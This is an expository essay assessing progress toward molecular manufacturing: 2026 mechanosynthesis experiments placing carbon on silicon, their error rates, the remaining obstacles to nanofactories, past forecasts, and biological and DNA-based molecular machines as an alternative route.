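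In the most common identified failure, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site. This happened nine times in the 351 operations. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool may bend sideways, that the hydrogen may tunnel across to it, or that the aim may be slightly off. Eleven more failures were one-off features that nobody could explain.

The lower rate in the last step may be partly chance, since with so few attempts the true figure could be anywhere from 68 to 93 per cent. But one wrong product kept appearing in that step and not in the earlier ones. Cowie and colleagues think the new carbon sometimes bonds to the neighbouring finished chain, either when the tool arrives or when the lengthened chain tips over. If so, the finished chain was interfering with further construction, a small example of the crowding expected from a modest fat-fingers problem. A builder would have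 to plan around it.

*Additive mechanosynthesis of carbon dimers through selective hydrogen depassivation* (Cowie and Inayeh, 2026), a conference abstract, describes the company's placement of carbon as the first controlled, repeatable example of adding material by mechanosynthesis. The claim to be first depends largely on the word "controlled", because Oyabu and colleagues had put silicon atoms back by mechanical force in 2003. However, they had neither a designed tool nor a way to supply an identical fresh one for each operation.

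This is much the same cycle that Moriarty doubted anyone would repeat several times within five years, and it took about twenty.

### Which bond breaks?

The dimer stays on the silicon if its bond to germanium breaks first, and leaves with the tool if its bond to silicon breaks first. The tool could also pull the silicon atom out of the crystal.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, calculated bond energies of 5.213 eV for germanium to carbon and 5.184 eV for silicon to carbon. Three bonds of 2.2 to 2.6 eV each hold a surface atom in the crystal. Breaking all three at once would take more energy than breaking either of the carbon bonds, but the crystal bonds can break one after another, which makes the atom easier to pull out.

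On these figures, the tool should almost always have kept its dimer, yet the dimer stayed behind in 93 per cent of attempts. Although the energy difference is only 0.029 eV, it is 84 times the thermal energy at 4 K. By the simple rule for two competing bonds, e^(−ΔE/kT), the dimer would stay behind about once in 10^36 attempts.

There are good reasons not to take the rule literally here. Such calculations can easily be off by more than 0.029 eV, and Cowie and colleagues, using a slightly different calculation, put the gap at 0.061 eV. Blue and colleagues acknowledge that such a small difference makes the product hard to predict. The rule also ignores the second bond that the dimer forms with the silicon once it is free.

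The 93 per cent also depends on how the team counts attempts. If a dimer bonded to the silicon and then came away with the tool, the next image would show no change, and the operator would go 0.05 nm deeper. The published rates describe only what happened once something had changed, so they don't show how often the tool took its dimer back before then. The 93 per cent is therefore not a direct measure of how sticky the finger is, though this may not matter much to a builder, since a tool that fails harmlessly can try again.

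The surface has as much influence as the tool. Blue and colleagues used the same germanium tool on bare silicon, without a hydrogen coat, and it left its carbon dimer in only 107 of 197 interactions, or 54 per cent. In many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom, which probably happened once in 351 operations on hydrogen-capped silicon. Because bare silicon has dangling bonds everywhere, the dimers that did stay landed in three different positions: across a trough, on top of a silicon pair, or between two pairs in the same row.

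The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the strength of the bond holding the dimer to 5.488 eV.

| | Germanium tool | Carbon tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bond holding the dimer | 5.213 eV | 5.488 eV |
| Compared with the silicon–carbon bond | 0.029 eV stronger | 0.304 eV stronger |
| Left its dimer on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 0 of 163 |
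| Removed a silicon atom | in many of the others | 63 of 63 at 4 K, 100 of 100 at 77 K |

The carbon tool never left its dimer behind. Blue and colleagues attribute this to the exchange of a single atom, but they also shortened the legs to reduce the number of ways the molecule can stand, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the atom. The bond energies still make the atom the more likely cause. The procedure also helps explain the perfect score. Because the tool's own bond is now too strong to break, the dimer either comes off the silicon alone, and the operator tries again, or brings a silicon atom with it.

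Calculated bond energies were thus a good guide when the gap was 0.3 eV but not when it was 0.03 eV. This is roughly as expected given the method's errors, and it suggests that designers should look for tools with a wide gap. The 77 K result is encouraging because the tool stayed selective despite the extra heat, and liquid nitrogen is enough to reach that temperature.

The team used the carbon tool to remove about ten silicon atoms at 77 K, making an L-shaped pit. One operation dislodged two silicon atoms and left one of them loose on the surface. The operator saw the loose atom in the next image and removed it with another tool, a first, very simple case of error correction.

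Bare silicon also rearranged itself, as Jones had warned surfaces do. When the team took one atom from each of two neighbouring pairs on either side of a trough, the two remaining atoms joined to form a new pair in the trough. In one case, several new pairs formed while the microscope was scanning. The hydrogen-capped surface behaved much better, which supports the usual reply from Drexler's side.

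### How do they know what they made?

*Additive Mechanosynthesis of C2H Moieties on Si(100):H Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Rohe, 2026) notes that products with only two carbon atoms are too small for most of the methods that identify chemicals on surfaces. The company instead infers what it has made from images and simulations.

One clue is the tool's image, which differs depending on whether the tool ends in iodine, a bare carbon dimer, hydrogen, or the germanium exposed when the dimer is lost. If the images show that the tool has lost its dimer, and a new feature has appeared on the probe exactly where the tool touched it, the dimer is probably there.

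The best supporting evidence comes from MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), who used an ordinary sharp tip instead of a molecular tool in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*. They put acetylene, which has two carbon atoms and two hydrogen atoms, on bare silicon at 4 K and fired electrons into single molecules. At 3.2 volts and above, some molecules moved or left the surface, and six turned into new features that never changed back into acetylene. These features had three shapes, matching the three that the germanium tool had left on bare silicon. In nine cases, further pulses turned one shape into another. The simplest explanation is that all three shapes are the same carbon dimer, without its hydrogen, in different positions.

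The simulated images are weaker evidence than they look because MacLean and colleagues made some choices in the simulation to fit the experiment. They shifted the energies to account for conditions in the microscope. For several features, they also used an arrangement of electrons that matched the experimental images better, although their calculations put another arrangement slightly lower in energy. They explain these choices openly.

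The four-carbon chain is less certain than the dimer. Its simulated image has a dark line that the real image lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. They also calculated that the chain's energy is more than 2 eV below that of any alternative they considered. This supports the chain but doesn't prove it, because at 4 K atoms can stay stuck in an arrangement that isn't the lowest in energy. The tool's before-and-after images are probably better evidence that the carbon moved across.

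Rohe describes a chemical test that may help identify features. The team placed groups of two carbon atoms with one or two hydrogen atoms attached, then converted one product into another with further reactions. If a feature responds to a tool as a known molecule should, we can be much more confident of what it is. The work also adds a group whose two ends are different, so a builder has to control its orientation.

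All of this work comes from one company. Blue and colleagues disclose that every author works or has worked there, that the company has filed patents on parts of the work, and that the underlying data are not public, though it will consider requests for them from academics. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments. MacLean and colleagues' paper, from July 2026, adds evidence that the dimers were correctly identified, but the largest structures are still those from May and June.

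### What is left of Smalley's argument?

The experiments refute Smalley's claim that each atom near the reaction needs its own finger. They used a single tool, which the microscope could move in three directions but could not tilt or turn. The tool's angle depended on how its three feet happened to bond to the sample. As Drexler had argued, the surrounding atoms did not need separate control.

These reactions also refute the general form of the sticky-fingers argument, because a tool that holds its dimer by a bond of more than 5 eV released it in the right place hundreds of times. They meet Smalley's challenge to describe precise chemistry without water or enzymes, since they all took place in a vacuum on a dry crystal.

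Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay in a cryonics newsletter, concludes that fat and sticky fingers are "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these limited systems. That conclusion is right for these reactions, though people who hope to have their frozen brains repaired one day have an obvious interest in it.

Smalley's better argument, that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction, still holds in a weaker form. This nearly happened on bare silicon, where the same tool making the same simple motion sometimes left carbon and sometimes removed silicon, and the carbon landed in several ways. The team dealt with this by covering most of the surface with hydrogen in one case and by changing the tool in the other. The designer has to solve the problem again for each new reaction and each new surface.

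His "very, very short list" of reliable reactions is still short. The company has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, place a carbon dimer, lengthen one, and place a few related groups that include hydrogen. All of these reactions took place on a single face of silicon at low temperature. Freitas and Merkle's tool set for diamond would need dozens of reaction sequences, and none of the company's products so far contains even one of the closed carbon cages that make up a diamond crystal. The X is nine separate bridges on a surface, the L is a pit, and the longest carbon chain has four atoms.

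## What stands between placing a few atoms and making products?

The largest structure built by mechanosynthesis has 18 carbon atoms. A small machine part would have many thousands, and a one-gram product would have about 5 × 10^22. Closing that gap requires far greater reliability and speed. The speed has to come from machines so small that even the first one would be hard to build with a microscope.

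### Yield and speed

Cowie and colleagues placed a carbon dimer correctly in 93 per cent of attempts. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, and nobody repairs the failures, then n steps all succeed with probability p^n. One example of a small machine part is a diamond cube 10 nm wide. Diamond has 176 atoms per cubic nanometre, so the cube holds about 176,000 atoms, or 88,000 dimers.

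| Success per step | All of 9 steps | All of 100 steps | All of 88,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 52% | 0.07% | effectively zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | effectively zero |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 41% |

To have an even chance of building the cube without a mistake, the builder must fail at a rate of no more than about one in 127,000 steps. Some mistakes would do little harm. A missing atom deep inside a block barely changes its stiffness, though one missing from a gear tooth might jam the gear. But a misplaced dimer also leaves the wrong surface for the next dimer to attach to.

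The work would also be slow. Each placement takes several images and repeated approaches, so ten minutes per dimer is a plausible assumption. At that rate, one microscope running nonstop would need about twenty months to build the cube.

A gram of diamond contains 2.5 × 10^22 dimers. One of Drexler's arms, placing a million dimers a second, would take about 800 million years to make a gram. Making a gram an hour would take roughly seven trillion such arms. Freitas, in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, assumes a 10 kg machine that makes a kilogram an hour, so it would need a thousand times as many arms. His low costs depend on this output. If the machine costs $4,400 and runs half the time for ten years, its price adds ten cents to each kilogram of product.

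Freitas and Merkle keep a list of unsolved problems, the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. It compares the roughly 5 × 10^25 operations needed to build a kilogram of diamond with the 10^24 transistor operations that a desktop computer performs without error every day. This is a good reason not to reject the idea just because it takes so many steps. But the computer can do this only because it has billions of transistors working at once, which a chip factory has already made.

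### Finding and repairing mistakes

Richard Jones criticised molecular manufacturing in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. Freitas and Merkle replied in a letter, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, that several of his points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They had a point, since no known law of physics forbids solving the problems below, but some of these problems may still prove too hard in practice.

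A builder who checks every step and repairs the failures can tolerate a fairly high failure rate. If 7 per cent of steps fail, building the 10 nm cube involves about 6,000 failures. The cube would still have an even chance of coming out perfect if no more than one repair in 9,000 went wrong.

So far, experimenters have made only very simple repairs, such as removing a loose silicon atom. The most common identified failure in placing carbon leaves a neighbouring silicon atom without its hydrogen. A builder could probably replace the missing hydrogen, because in 2017 Taleana Huff and colleagues used a microscope tip to bond single hydrogen atoms to silicon mechanically. The one-off features that nobody could explain are harder to repair, since nobody can plan a repair without knowing what is there. The builder also has to make any repair before the next layer covers the mistake.

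Scanning an image takes far longer than the reaction. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects builders to test every step at first and later only finished parts, a change it calls "probably key" to running many production lines in parallel. Inspection can therefore help build the first few parts, but a fast factory will need reactions that rarely fail.

### Reloading the tools

All the molecular tools in these experiments work only once, and the operator then moves on to a fresh molecule.

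This would be manageable for the 10 nm cube. If the 88,000 tools were upright molecules standing 50 nm apart, they would fit in a square about 15 micrometres wide. The microscope would have to travel across it and return to the same atom each time. The Nanofactory Collaboration says the most urgently needed experimental capability is a positioning system accurate to between 0.02 and 0.05 nm over round trips of a micrometre.

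Single-use tools are impractical for making a gram of product. The iodine cap and the germanium atom alone weigh about eight times as much as the two carbon atoms the tool delivers, so each gram of diamond would use up many grams of elaborate molecules. A factory would instead have to reload its tools from a simple gas such as acetylene. Freitas and Merkle calculated reloading reactions for their nine tools in 2008, but Biostasis still lists reloading among the open questions after the 2026 experiments.

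### Supplying clean material

The Nanofactory Collaboration suggests two ways to supply the raw material. A tool could pick up molecules from a surface, or something like Drexler's sorting wheels could bring them in from a gas or liquid. The microscope experiments already do something like the first, except that chemists make each loaded tool beforehand. A factory that makes kilograms would need the second, but nobody has built the wheels.

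Stray molecules are a more immediate problem. In a typical ultra-high vacuum, at about a trillionth of atmospheric pressure, the Collaboration estimates that a stray molecule hits an exposed site after about 1,000 seconds on average. A site left bare for ten minutes has a 45 per cent chance of contamination. A completely bare diamond face 10 nm square has about 1,600 surface atoms, so a molecule would hit one of them every 0.6 seconds. The builder would have to keep most of the face capped with hydrogen and uncover only a few atoms at a time.

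The experiments at 4 K largely avoid this because the cold walls around the sample freeze nearly every gas. A warmer factory could work inside tiny sealed chambers. At the same low pressure, a chamber of 10,000 cubic micrometres would contain about a third of a gas molecule on average. But its walls, seals and moving parts would have to give off almost no gas, which engineers would need to test.

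### Building in three dimensions

In 2023 Philip Moriarty told titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe (*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, 2023). The 2026 experiments come closer, because the tool brings carbon to the surface from outside instead of just pushing it along the surface. But each chain still lies flat on the silicon. To build diamond, the carbon has to bond into closed cages, and each layer has to have the right dangling bonds for the next layer to attach to.

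The microscope may also stop working as the structure grows, because an STM works only on conductors and pure diamond is an insulator. A builder could add boron atoms to make the diamond conduct, but that would require another tool. The builder could instead image the diamond by measuring force, though Moriarty's group had little success with that.

A finished part also has to come off the surface. The Nanofactory Collaboration considers building parts on small piers or on a layer that dissolves, then lifting them with grippers that use weak forces. It also suggests starting from the small cage-shaped hydrocarbons in petroleum, because adding ten carbon atoms at a time would take a fifth as many steps as adding two. This seems sensible, although the builder would still need to remove hydrogen wherever two cages join.

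### Working warmer

Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms at 77 K, but the published placements of carbon all took place at 4 K, where almost anything stays put. By the usual estimate of how often heat carries atoms over an energy barrier, a structure needs a barrier of only 0.015 eV to last two weeks at 4 K, about 0.3 eV at 77 K, and about 1.1 eV at room temperature. Strong bonds hold the dimers at both ends, so they may well last at higher temperatures too, but their survival at 4 K is little evidence of this.

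A factory could run cold. Biostasis reasonably points out that chip factories also use extreme conditions to make devices that work in ordinary ones. The drawback is the power needed for refrigeration. If making a kilogram of diamond an hour releases 7 kilowatts of heat, a perfect refrigerator would need about 20 kilowatts to remove it at 77 K, and about 500 kilowatts at 4 K. Real refrigerators need several times more. A factory at 77 K therefore looks expensive but possible, while one at 4 K looks impractical for anything sold by the kilogram.

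### Running many probes at once

An ordinary microscope cannot place a million dimers a second, because its scanner is too heavy to move accurately at that speed. Using more microscopes would still be too slow. In the early 2000s IBM built a chip with 1,024 AFM tips, which stored data as tiny dents in plastic. If each tip could place a dimer every ten minutes, the chip would make the equivalent of one to two 10 nm cubes a day, and would need more than 400 trillion years to make a gram.

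In inverted-mode STM, one flat probe could press against many molecules at once, but the molecules land at random, so they would add carbon at random places on the probe. The microscope also measures only the total current, so the operator couldn't tell which molecules had reacted. Researchers would first have to arrange the molecules in a regular pattern and find another way to check the results. The Nanofactory Collaboration proposes a more modest first test, in which an array of tips would add or remove hydrogen at several places on a diamond surface at once.

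### Making the first useful part

Only other small machines could plausibly make seven trillion arms. The hard part is building the first machine that can copy itself. From there, reaching seven trillion would take about 43 doublings, or six weeks at one doubling a day.

At ten minutes per dimer, one microscope would need 38 years to place the four million atoms of Drexler's arm. At one dimer a second, it would need 23 days, but the arm would also need joints that turn, a motor, and a supply of loaded tools. Phoenix expected that a few reliable reactions would be enough to build bulk diamond, with adjustments at edges, and he may be right. He also showed how many small fabricators could work together as a factory, but he assumed that someone had already built the first fabricator, which nobody knows how to do.

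The 2026 experiments have not yet begun this step. Chemists made the molecular tools in flasks, and lithography and etching shaped the silicon probe, so none of the equipment came from mechanosynthesis. This matters little for the tools, because ordinary chemistry can make enormous numbers of identical molecules at once, but it does matter for levers, bearings and arms, which ordinary chemistry cannot easily make. The first real evidence of bootstrapping would be a lever, bearing or arm made by mechanosynthesis that helped make the next one.

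### The published route and the earlier schedule

The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a non-profit with revenue of $2,194 in 2013, published a route to a nanofactory in 2025. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes it as the first comprehensive account of an experimental path directly to a working factory. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap*, a web page begun in 2006 and updated in 2025, dates the main report "2008/2025" and two companion reports "2009/2025" and "2010/2025". Freitas and Merkle therefore drew up the route long before the experiments on silicon.

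The route goes straight for diamond, without first building machines from softer materials. The Collaboration divides the work into four capabilities:

1. **Diamond mechanosynthesis.** A tool makes small parts by adding and removing atoms.
2. **Programmable assembly.** Computer-controlled grippers join the parts into components such as gear trains and motors.
3. **Parallel assembly.** Millions of production lines do this at the same time.
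4. **Nanomechanical design.** Engineers develop the software and the libraries of parts that the other three need.

The companion reports cover the "molecular workstation", a laboratory machine for the first of these capabilities. Brian Wang's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* lists its main requirements as extremely fine positioning, a set of molecular tools, prepared surfaces, and reactions that work without a voltage. Wang, an early investor in the company behind the silicon experiments, estimates that published work meets 60 to 70 per cent of the early requirements. This is a count of requirements, and the missing ones include diamond surfaces and several tools working together, which may be the hardest to achieve.

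The Collaboration's own milestones give a clearer picture. It would prefer the early ones on diamond, but does not insist on it.

| Milestone | Done by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Remove hydrogen by force alone | yes, on silicon |
| Add hydrogen by force alone | yes, on silicon, with an ordinary tip |
| Place a carbon dimer by force alone | yes, on silicon |
| Carry out two or more reactions at one site | yes, on silicon |
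| Build a new diamond-like structure on diamond, repeatably | no |
| Build a sizeable three-dimensional structure | no |
| Build a curved, strained structure | no |
| Work at several sites at once with an array of tools | no |
| Join two finished parts | no |

The earlier schedule was much too optimistic. According to titotal, the Collaboration expected to complete the first three steps, up to and including parallel assembly, by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As of late 2026, researchers have carried out only parts of the first step, on a different material.

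Lack of money explains some of the delay. The Nanofactory Collaboration thought it needed $1 million to $5 million a year, but its members contributed time and equipment that it valued at only about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. The company that did the silicon experiments had much more. Wang reports that it had a $40 million agreement with the Canadian government, on top of its parent company's investment, and that its experimental programme took more than 15 years. So the work was harder than the schedule assumed, even with good funding.

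### What outside reviews concluded

The Royal Society's 2004 report dismissed such machines because it found no published evidence that they were possible and no interest in developing them from mainstream science or industry, as Open Philanthropy notes. The 2026 experiments weaken both reasons. They provide direct evidence for the basic chemical operation, though not for a working machine, and a company with government support is developing it.

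In its 2006 review, a US National Research Council committee accepted that self-assembly could make simple materials and devices, but thought it unlikely to make complex ones in quantity, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of parts. The committee doubted that anyone could yet predict how well Drexler's alternative would perform. It knew of no experiments that would support such predictions, so it recommended doing some.

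Supporters welcomed this. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called the result "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC". The writer guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the review committee and the Foresight Institute's board, had played a large part in it. The recommendation was sensible regardless of his role.

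The silicon experiments are the kind of work the committee asked for. They measured error rates for a handful of reactions, and the rates in the carbon-building steps were between 3 and 16 per cent, compared with Drexler's figure of about one in 10^15 for a mature factory. They give almost no information about a factory's speed or efficiency, because a person operates the microscope and most of the time goes on imaging. The committee's main reason for doubt therefore still applies to the factory as a whole.

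Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation, which GiveWell called a "shallow overview", relied mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone. The five generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle. Open Philanthropy did not try to settle the technical arguments and found no scientific consensus.

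The new results support the interviewees' cautious optimism but do not resolve the main reservations. Hydrogen-capped silicon is one of the few surfaces Moriarty considered suitable, and microscope experiments do not test Jones's doubts about getting from soft machines to hard ones.

The people Open Philanthropy spoke to also thought that a sudden advance towards dangerous capabilities was very unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless it came from a secret project. This is slightly less reassuring after 2023, when titotal surveyed the field carefully and judged research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" while the company in Ottawa was working on closely related chemistry with little publicity. But the advance titotal missed was small, and a programme that could build a factory would be much harder to overlook.

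### Forecasts of when it will arrive

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1995 | about 2015 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | 1999 | no later than 2010 |
| Freitas and Merkle | 2004 | first assembler or nanofactory in 2015–2019 |
| Mihail Roco, US nanotechnology adviser | 2006 | advanced uses such as nanorobotics in 10–30 years |
| Drexler and Phoenix | 2015 | possibly within a decade, with large investment and an agreed plan |
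| titotal | 2023 | at least 60 years at the current pace, if ever |

Yudkowsky reported Drexler's 1995 figure, and titotal quotes both. The Nanofactory Collaboration quotes Roco, whose range runs to 2036 and covers a wider field than Drexler's factory. In 2015, Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone expected Drexler's kind of manufacturing to take longer than Drexler and Phoenix did, but Open Philanthropy gives no dates for them.

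The unconditional forecasts from Drexler's side have all failed except the Collaboration's forecast of 2030, which now looks unachievable. Drexler and Phoenix's forecast of 2015 depended on investment and agreement that never came, so it is hard to count it for or against them.

Titotal was too pessimistic about the first step, writing that placing a single dimer had "turned out to be too hard". Less than three years later, Cowie and colleagues reported doing it nearly two hundred times. This result justifies putting somewhat less weight on the figure of 60 years, but not replacing it with a decade, because most of the work lies in the later steps. None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how long each missing capability would take. Titotal's also assumes that research continues at its 2023 pace, which AI could change.

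## Could machines made of DNA and protein get there instead?

Machines made of DNA and protein might get there. Cells already build molecules to specification at room temperature, and chemists have made a few simple machines that do something similar. A test tube can hold trillions of such machines, whereas a microscope places one pair of atoms every few minutes. But their products are soft, and nobody has yet taken the hardest step, which is using a soft machine to build a stiff one.

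### The ribosome as an assembler

The ribosome is the nearest thing to a working programmable assembler. It is a lump of RNA and protein, about 20 nm across in bacteria, that makes a cell's proteins. Its program is a strand of messenger RNA, whose four kinds of chemical "letter" work in groups of three. Of the 64 possible triplets, 61 stand for one of the twenty amino acids and three mean "stop". Each amino acid goes on in three steps:

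1. **Matching.** Transfer RNAs (tRNAs), small molecules that each carry an amino acid, drift into the ribosome at random. One stays if its own three letters pair with the next triplet of the program.
2. **Bonding.** The new amino acid now lies beside the end of the growing chain. The two react, and the chain moves onto the new tRNA.
3. **Moving on.** The ribosome shifts along the program by three letters, and the empty tRNA leaves.

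The ribosome holds the two reactants side by side in separate pockets, and random motion, rather than a mechanical arm, brings them together. In *Atomistic simulations of the Escherichia coli ribosome provide selection criteria*, Watson, Knudson and colleagues (2023) used an electron microscope to image frozen ribosomes with an amino acid in each pocket. The nitrogen atom of one was 0.33 nm from the carbon atom it would normally bond to, about two and a half times the length of the finished bond. *Substrate-assisted catalysis of peptide bond formation by the ribosome* (2004) reports that the ribosome speeds up this reaction at least ten-million-fold. A reaction that takes a twentieth of a second in the ribosome would therefore take at least about six days without it.

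The ribosome's pockets suit amino acids and little else. Watson and colleagues simulated seven unusual building blocks in these pockets. The ones that react well tended to sit with the two reacting atoms less than 0.4 nm apart and at a suitable angle. One block reacts more than ten times as well as its mirror image. Biochemists have gotten ribosomes to accept over 200 unnatural amino acids, but a very different building block may need a redesigned ribosome, just as a new reaction on silicon may need a new tool.

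The ribosome makes only chains because it carries out one kind of reaction, which joins the front of one amino acid to the back of another. It controls the order of the amino acids but not their final positions, because the chain folds by itself afterwards. Diamond needs up to four strong bonds at each carbon atom, in fixed directions, and the ribosome cannot make them.

A ribosome in the bacterium *E. coli* adds 12 to 21 amino acids a second, according to BioNumbers' *Peptide chain elongation rate*, so a protein of 300 amino acids takes 14 to 25 seconds. BioNumbers' *Misincorporation rate of Amino acids in translation* puts the error rate at one wrong amino acid in 1,000 to 10,000. At such rates, about 15 per cent of average-length proteins contain a mistake, according to *Aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases*, a review of the enzymes that attach amino acids to tRNAs.

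Matching alone would produce far more errors, because a wrong tRNA may bind only one or two hydrogen bonds less tightly than the right one, and there are many more wrong ones. *Many will enter, few will win* estimates that the error rate would be above 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, only about one 300-link chain in five million would be perfect. The ribosome therefore gives each tRNA a second chance to fall off, after a step that burns fuel and is hard to reverse. If one wrong tRNA in 50 survived each stage, only one in 2,500 would survive both.

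The ribosome proves that programmable molecular assembly is possible, as Drexler's supporters say. The ribosome is much weaker evidence for the nanofactory, whose proposed error rate is at least a hundred billion times lower. At the ribosome's best error rate, a builder would complete the 10 nm diamond cube without a mistake about once in 6,600 attempts.

### Machines that run on heat

Soft machines depend on thermal motion, which a stiff arm has to resist. In water, a small molecule diffuses 10 nm in about 30 billionths of a second, so a soft machine needs no conveyor belt to bring it parts. Self-assembly also depends on this motion.

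Random motion also drives soft motors, with the help of a ratchet. A part jiggles back and forth between positions on a track. If something blocks its return after each forward jiggle, the part advances even though nothing pushed it. The block has to use energy, since otherwise heat would open it as often as it closed. Cells often get this energy from ATP, a fuel molecule that releases roughly 20 kT. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo around cells, uses one ATP for each 8 nm step along its track.

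The ribosome moves in a similar way. In a test tube, its tRNAs can spontaneously make the first half of the shift to the next triplet, and can slip back. In the cell, a helper protein that uses chemical fuel keeps them moving forwards.

Richard Jones thinks nanotechnology should use biology's methods. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he argued that at the nanoscale, unlike in a workshop, water is effectively very thick, everything shakes, and surfaces stick together. Life has had billions of years to evolve ways to exploit these conditions, which mechanical engineers mostly treat as a nuisance. Jones expected the quickest progress to come from taking motors and other parts out of cells and reassembling them, followed by synthetic materials that copy biology's methods. He did not think Drexler's rigid machines broke any physical law, but he called them the approach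 "least likely to deliver results".

Drexler complained to Jones that evolution has never explored machines that work without water. Jones conceded on Soft Machines that a design is optimal only for particular surroundings, and that rigid machines might work in a vacuum at 3 K. He was more interested in machines that work in water at room temperature, largely because of medicine. A supporter replied that Drexler's calculations were mostly for room temperature, and that a device could keep a dry interior behind a soft coating. Jones expected proteins in the blood to stick to such a device and clog its valves.

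Jones has the better case for anything that must work inside the body. His argument is much weaker against a sealed, dry factory, since evolution had no way to try one. He and Drexler agree about where to begin. Open Philanthropy lists both of them, along with Adam Marblestone, among those who expect more from the soft route than from microscopes. But Jones and Drexler have different goals, because Drexler wants to use soft machines to make hard ones.

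### What chemists have built

The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Bernard Feringa for designing and making molecular machines. Sauvage linked two ring-shaped molecules like links in a chain in 1983. Stoddart threaded a ring onto a molecular axle in 1991 and got it to shuttle between two stops. In 1999 Feringa made a molecular motor that turns in one direction when light shines on it. The chemists made all of these molecules by ordinary chemistry in flasks, and none of the molecules built anything else.

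David Leigh's group used a ring and an axle to make a machine that does build a molecule. *Sequence-specific peptide synthesis by an artificial small-molecule machine* (Lewandowski, De Bo and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works. Three amino acids are attached along the axle, each too bulky for the ring to pass. A sulphur atom on the ring removes the first amino acid and transfers it to the end of a short chain that the ring carries. With that amino acid out of the way, heat moves the ring along to the next one. After the third, the ring slips off the axle with the finished chain.

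About 10^18 of these machines, working at once, made milligrams of the product. A later version joined four amino acids with no detectable errors in their order. But the machine is slow and can be used only once. According to the Foresight Institute's *Artificial molecular machine synthesizes a small peptide*, the order of the amino acids on the axle sets their order in the product. A chemist therefore has to do most of the machine's intended work beforehand by putting them in order.

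| | Ribosome | Leigh's machine | Drexler's factory arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12–21 amino acids a second | about 12 hours per amino acid | a million operations a second |
| Errors | 1 in 1,000–10,000 | none detected | 1 in 10^15 |
| Program | reusable RNA strand | axle, used up as it runs | computer file |
| Status | in every cell | made in 2013 | calculated only |

In 2017 Salma Kassem and others in Leigh's group came closer to positional control with a machine whose short arm swings a molecule between two catalytic sites. By choosing which site acts at each stage, the researchers could favour any one of four products that have the same atoms and bonds but different three-dimensional shapes.

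DNA is easier to design with than most molecules because its strands pair by simple rules. In 2010 Hongzhou Gu, Nadrian Seeman and colleagues built an assembly line on a flat sheet of folded DNA. A DNA "walker" moved past three stations, each of which could either load a gold particle onto it or not, so the line could make eight products. The researchers moved the walker by adding DNA strands at each step, which was slow.

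Electric fields can move DNA machines much faster. In 2018 Enzo Kopperger and colleagues attached a 25 nm DNA arm to a DNA plate 55 nm square and used electric fields to swing the arm between chosen positions in milliseconds. The arm could carry molecules and pull short DNA strands apart. But it exerted only trillionths of a newton, whereas Drexler's machines might use a billionth of a newton to drive a reaction.

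DNA machines can also use ratchets. In 2022 Anna-Katharina Pumm, Hendrik Dietz and colleagues described a DNA motor with a long rotor arm and built-in obstacles. An alternating electric field, which on its own favours neither direction, drove the arm round at up to 250 turns a minute. The motor's torque reached about 10 piconewton-nanometres, or roughly 2.4 times kT for each radian of turn. This is respectable compared with that of a biological motor, but very little for machining.

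The most factory-like example is a DNA robot about 100 nm across, made in 2023 by Feng Zhou and colleagues, including Seeman. It grips separate parts, folds to line them up, and holds them while ultraviolet light welds them together. It then lets go and returns to its starting shape. It can also make copies of itself from prepared DNA parts. This is real positional assembly by a soft machine, although external changes in temperature and light control each stage, and both the parts and the products are DNA.

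Designed proteins are stiffer than DNA and offer a wider range of chemistry, but protein machines are less advanced than DNA ones. In 2022 Alexis Courbet and colleagues designed protein axles and rings that fitted together at several possible angles. These worked as bearings but had no motor, so only heat turned them, in either direction. In 2025 Adam Broerman and colleagues designed proteins that release a partner up to 5,700 times faster when another molecule binds and strains them. A protein gripper would need this ability, since a grip strong enough to hold a part is usually slow to release it.

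### Using proteins to make minerals

In bone and seashell, soft molecules control how hard materials form. A protein with charged groups at the right spacing can attract ions and make them more likely to crystallise in a particular way. *Tuning organic–inorganic interactions* (O'Mahony, 2019) describes a protein that researchers at the University of Washington and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory designed to control how proteins and minerals meet. In 2023, members of the same collaboration used designed proteins to make calcium carbonate crystallise directly as calcite in conditions where a different mineral would normally appear first. The laboratory's *Designing Protein-Material Interfaces* (2026) summarises the collaboration's review of such work.

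The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is now funding a much larger attempt. ARIA's *Universal Fabricators* describes a £50 million programme in which 11 teams aim to make three things that industry cannot mass-produce: hollow optical fibres, membranes with identical pores for extracting lithium, and strong magnets without rare-earth elements. As of December 2026, the programme is still looking for partners to measure what the teams make.

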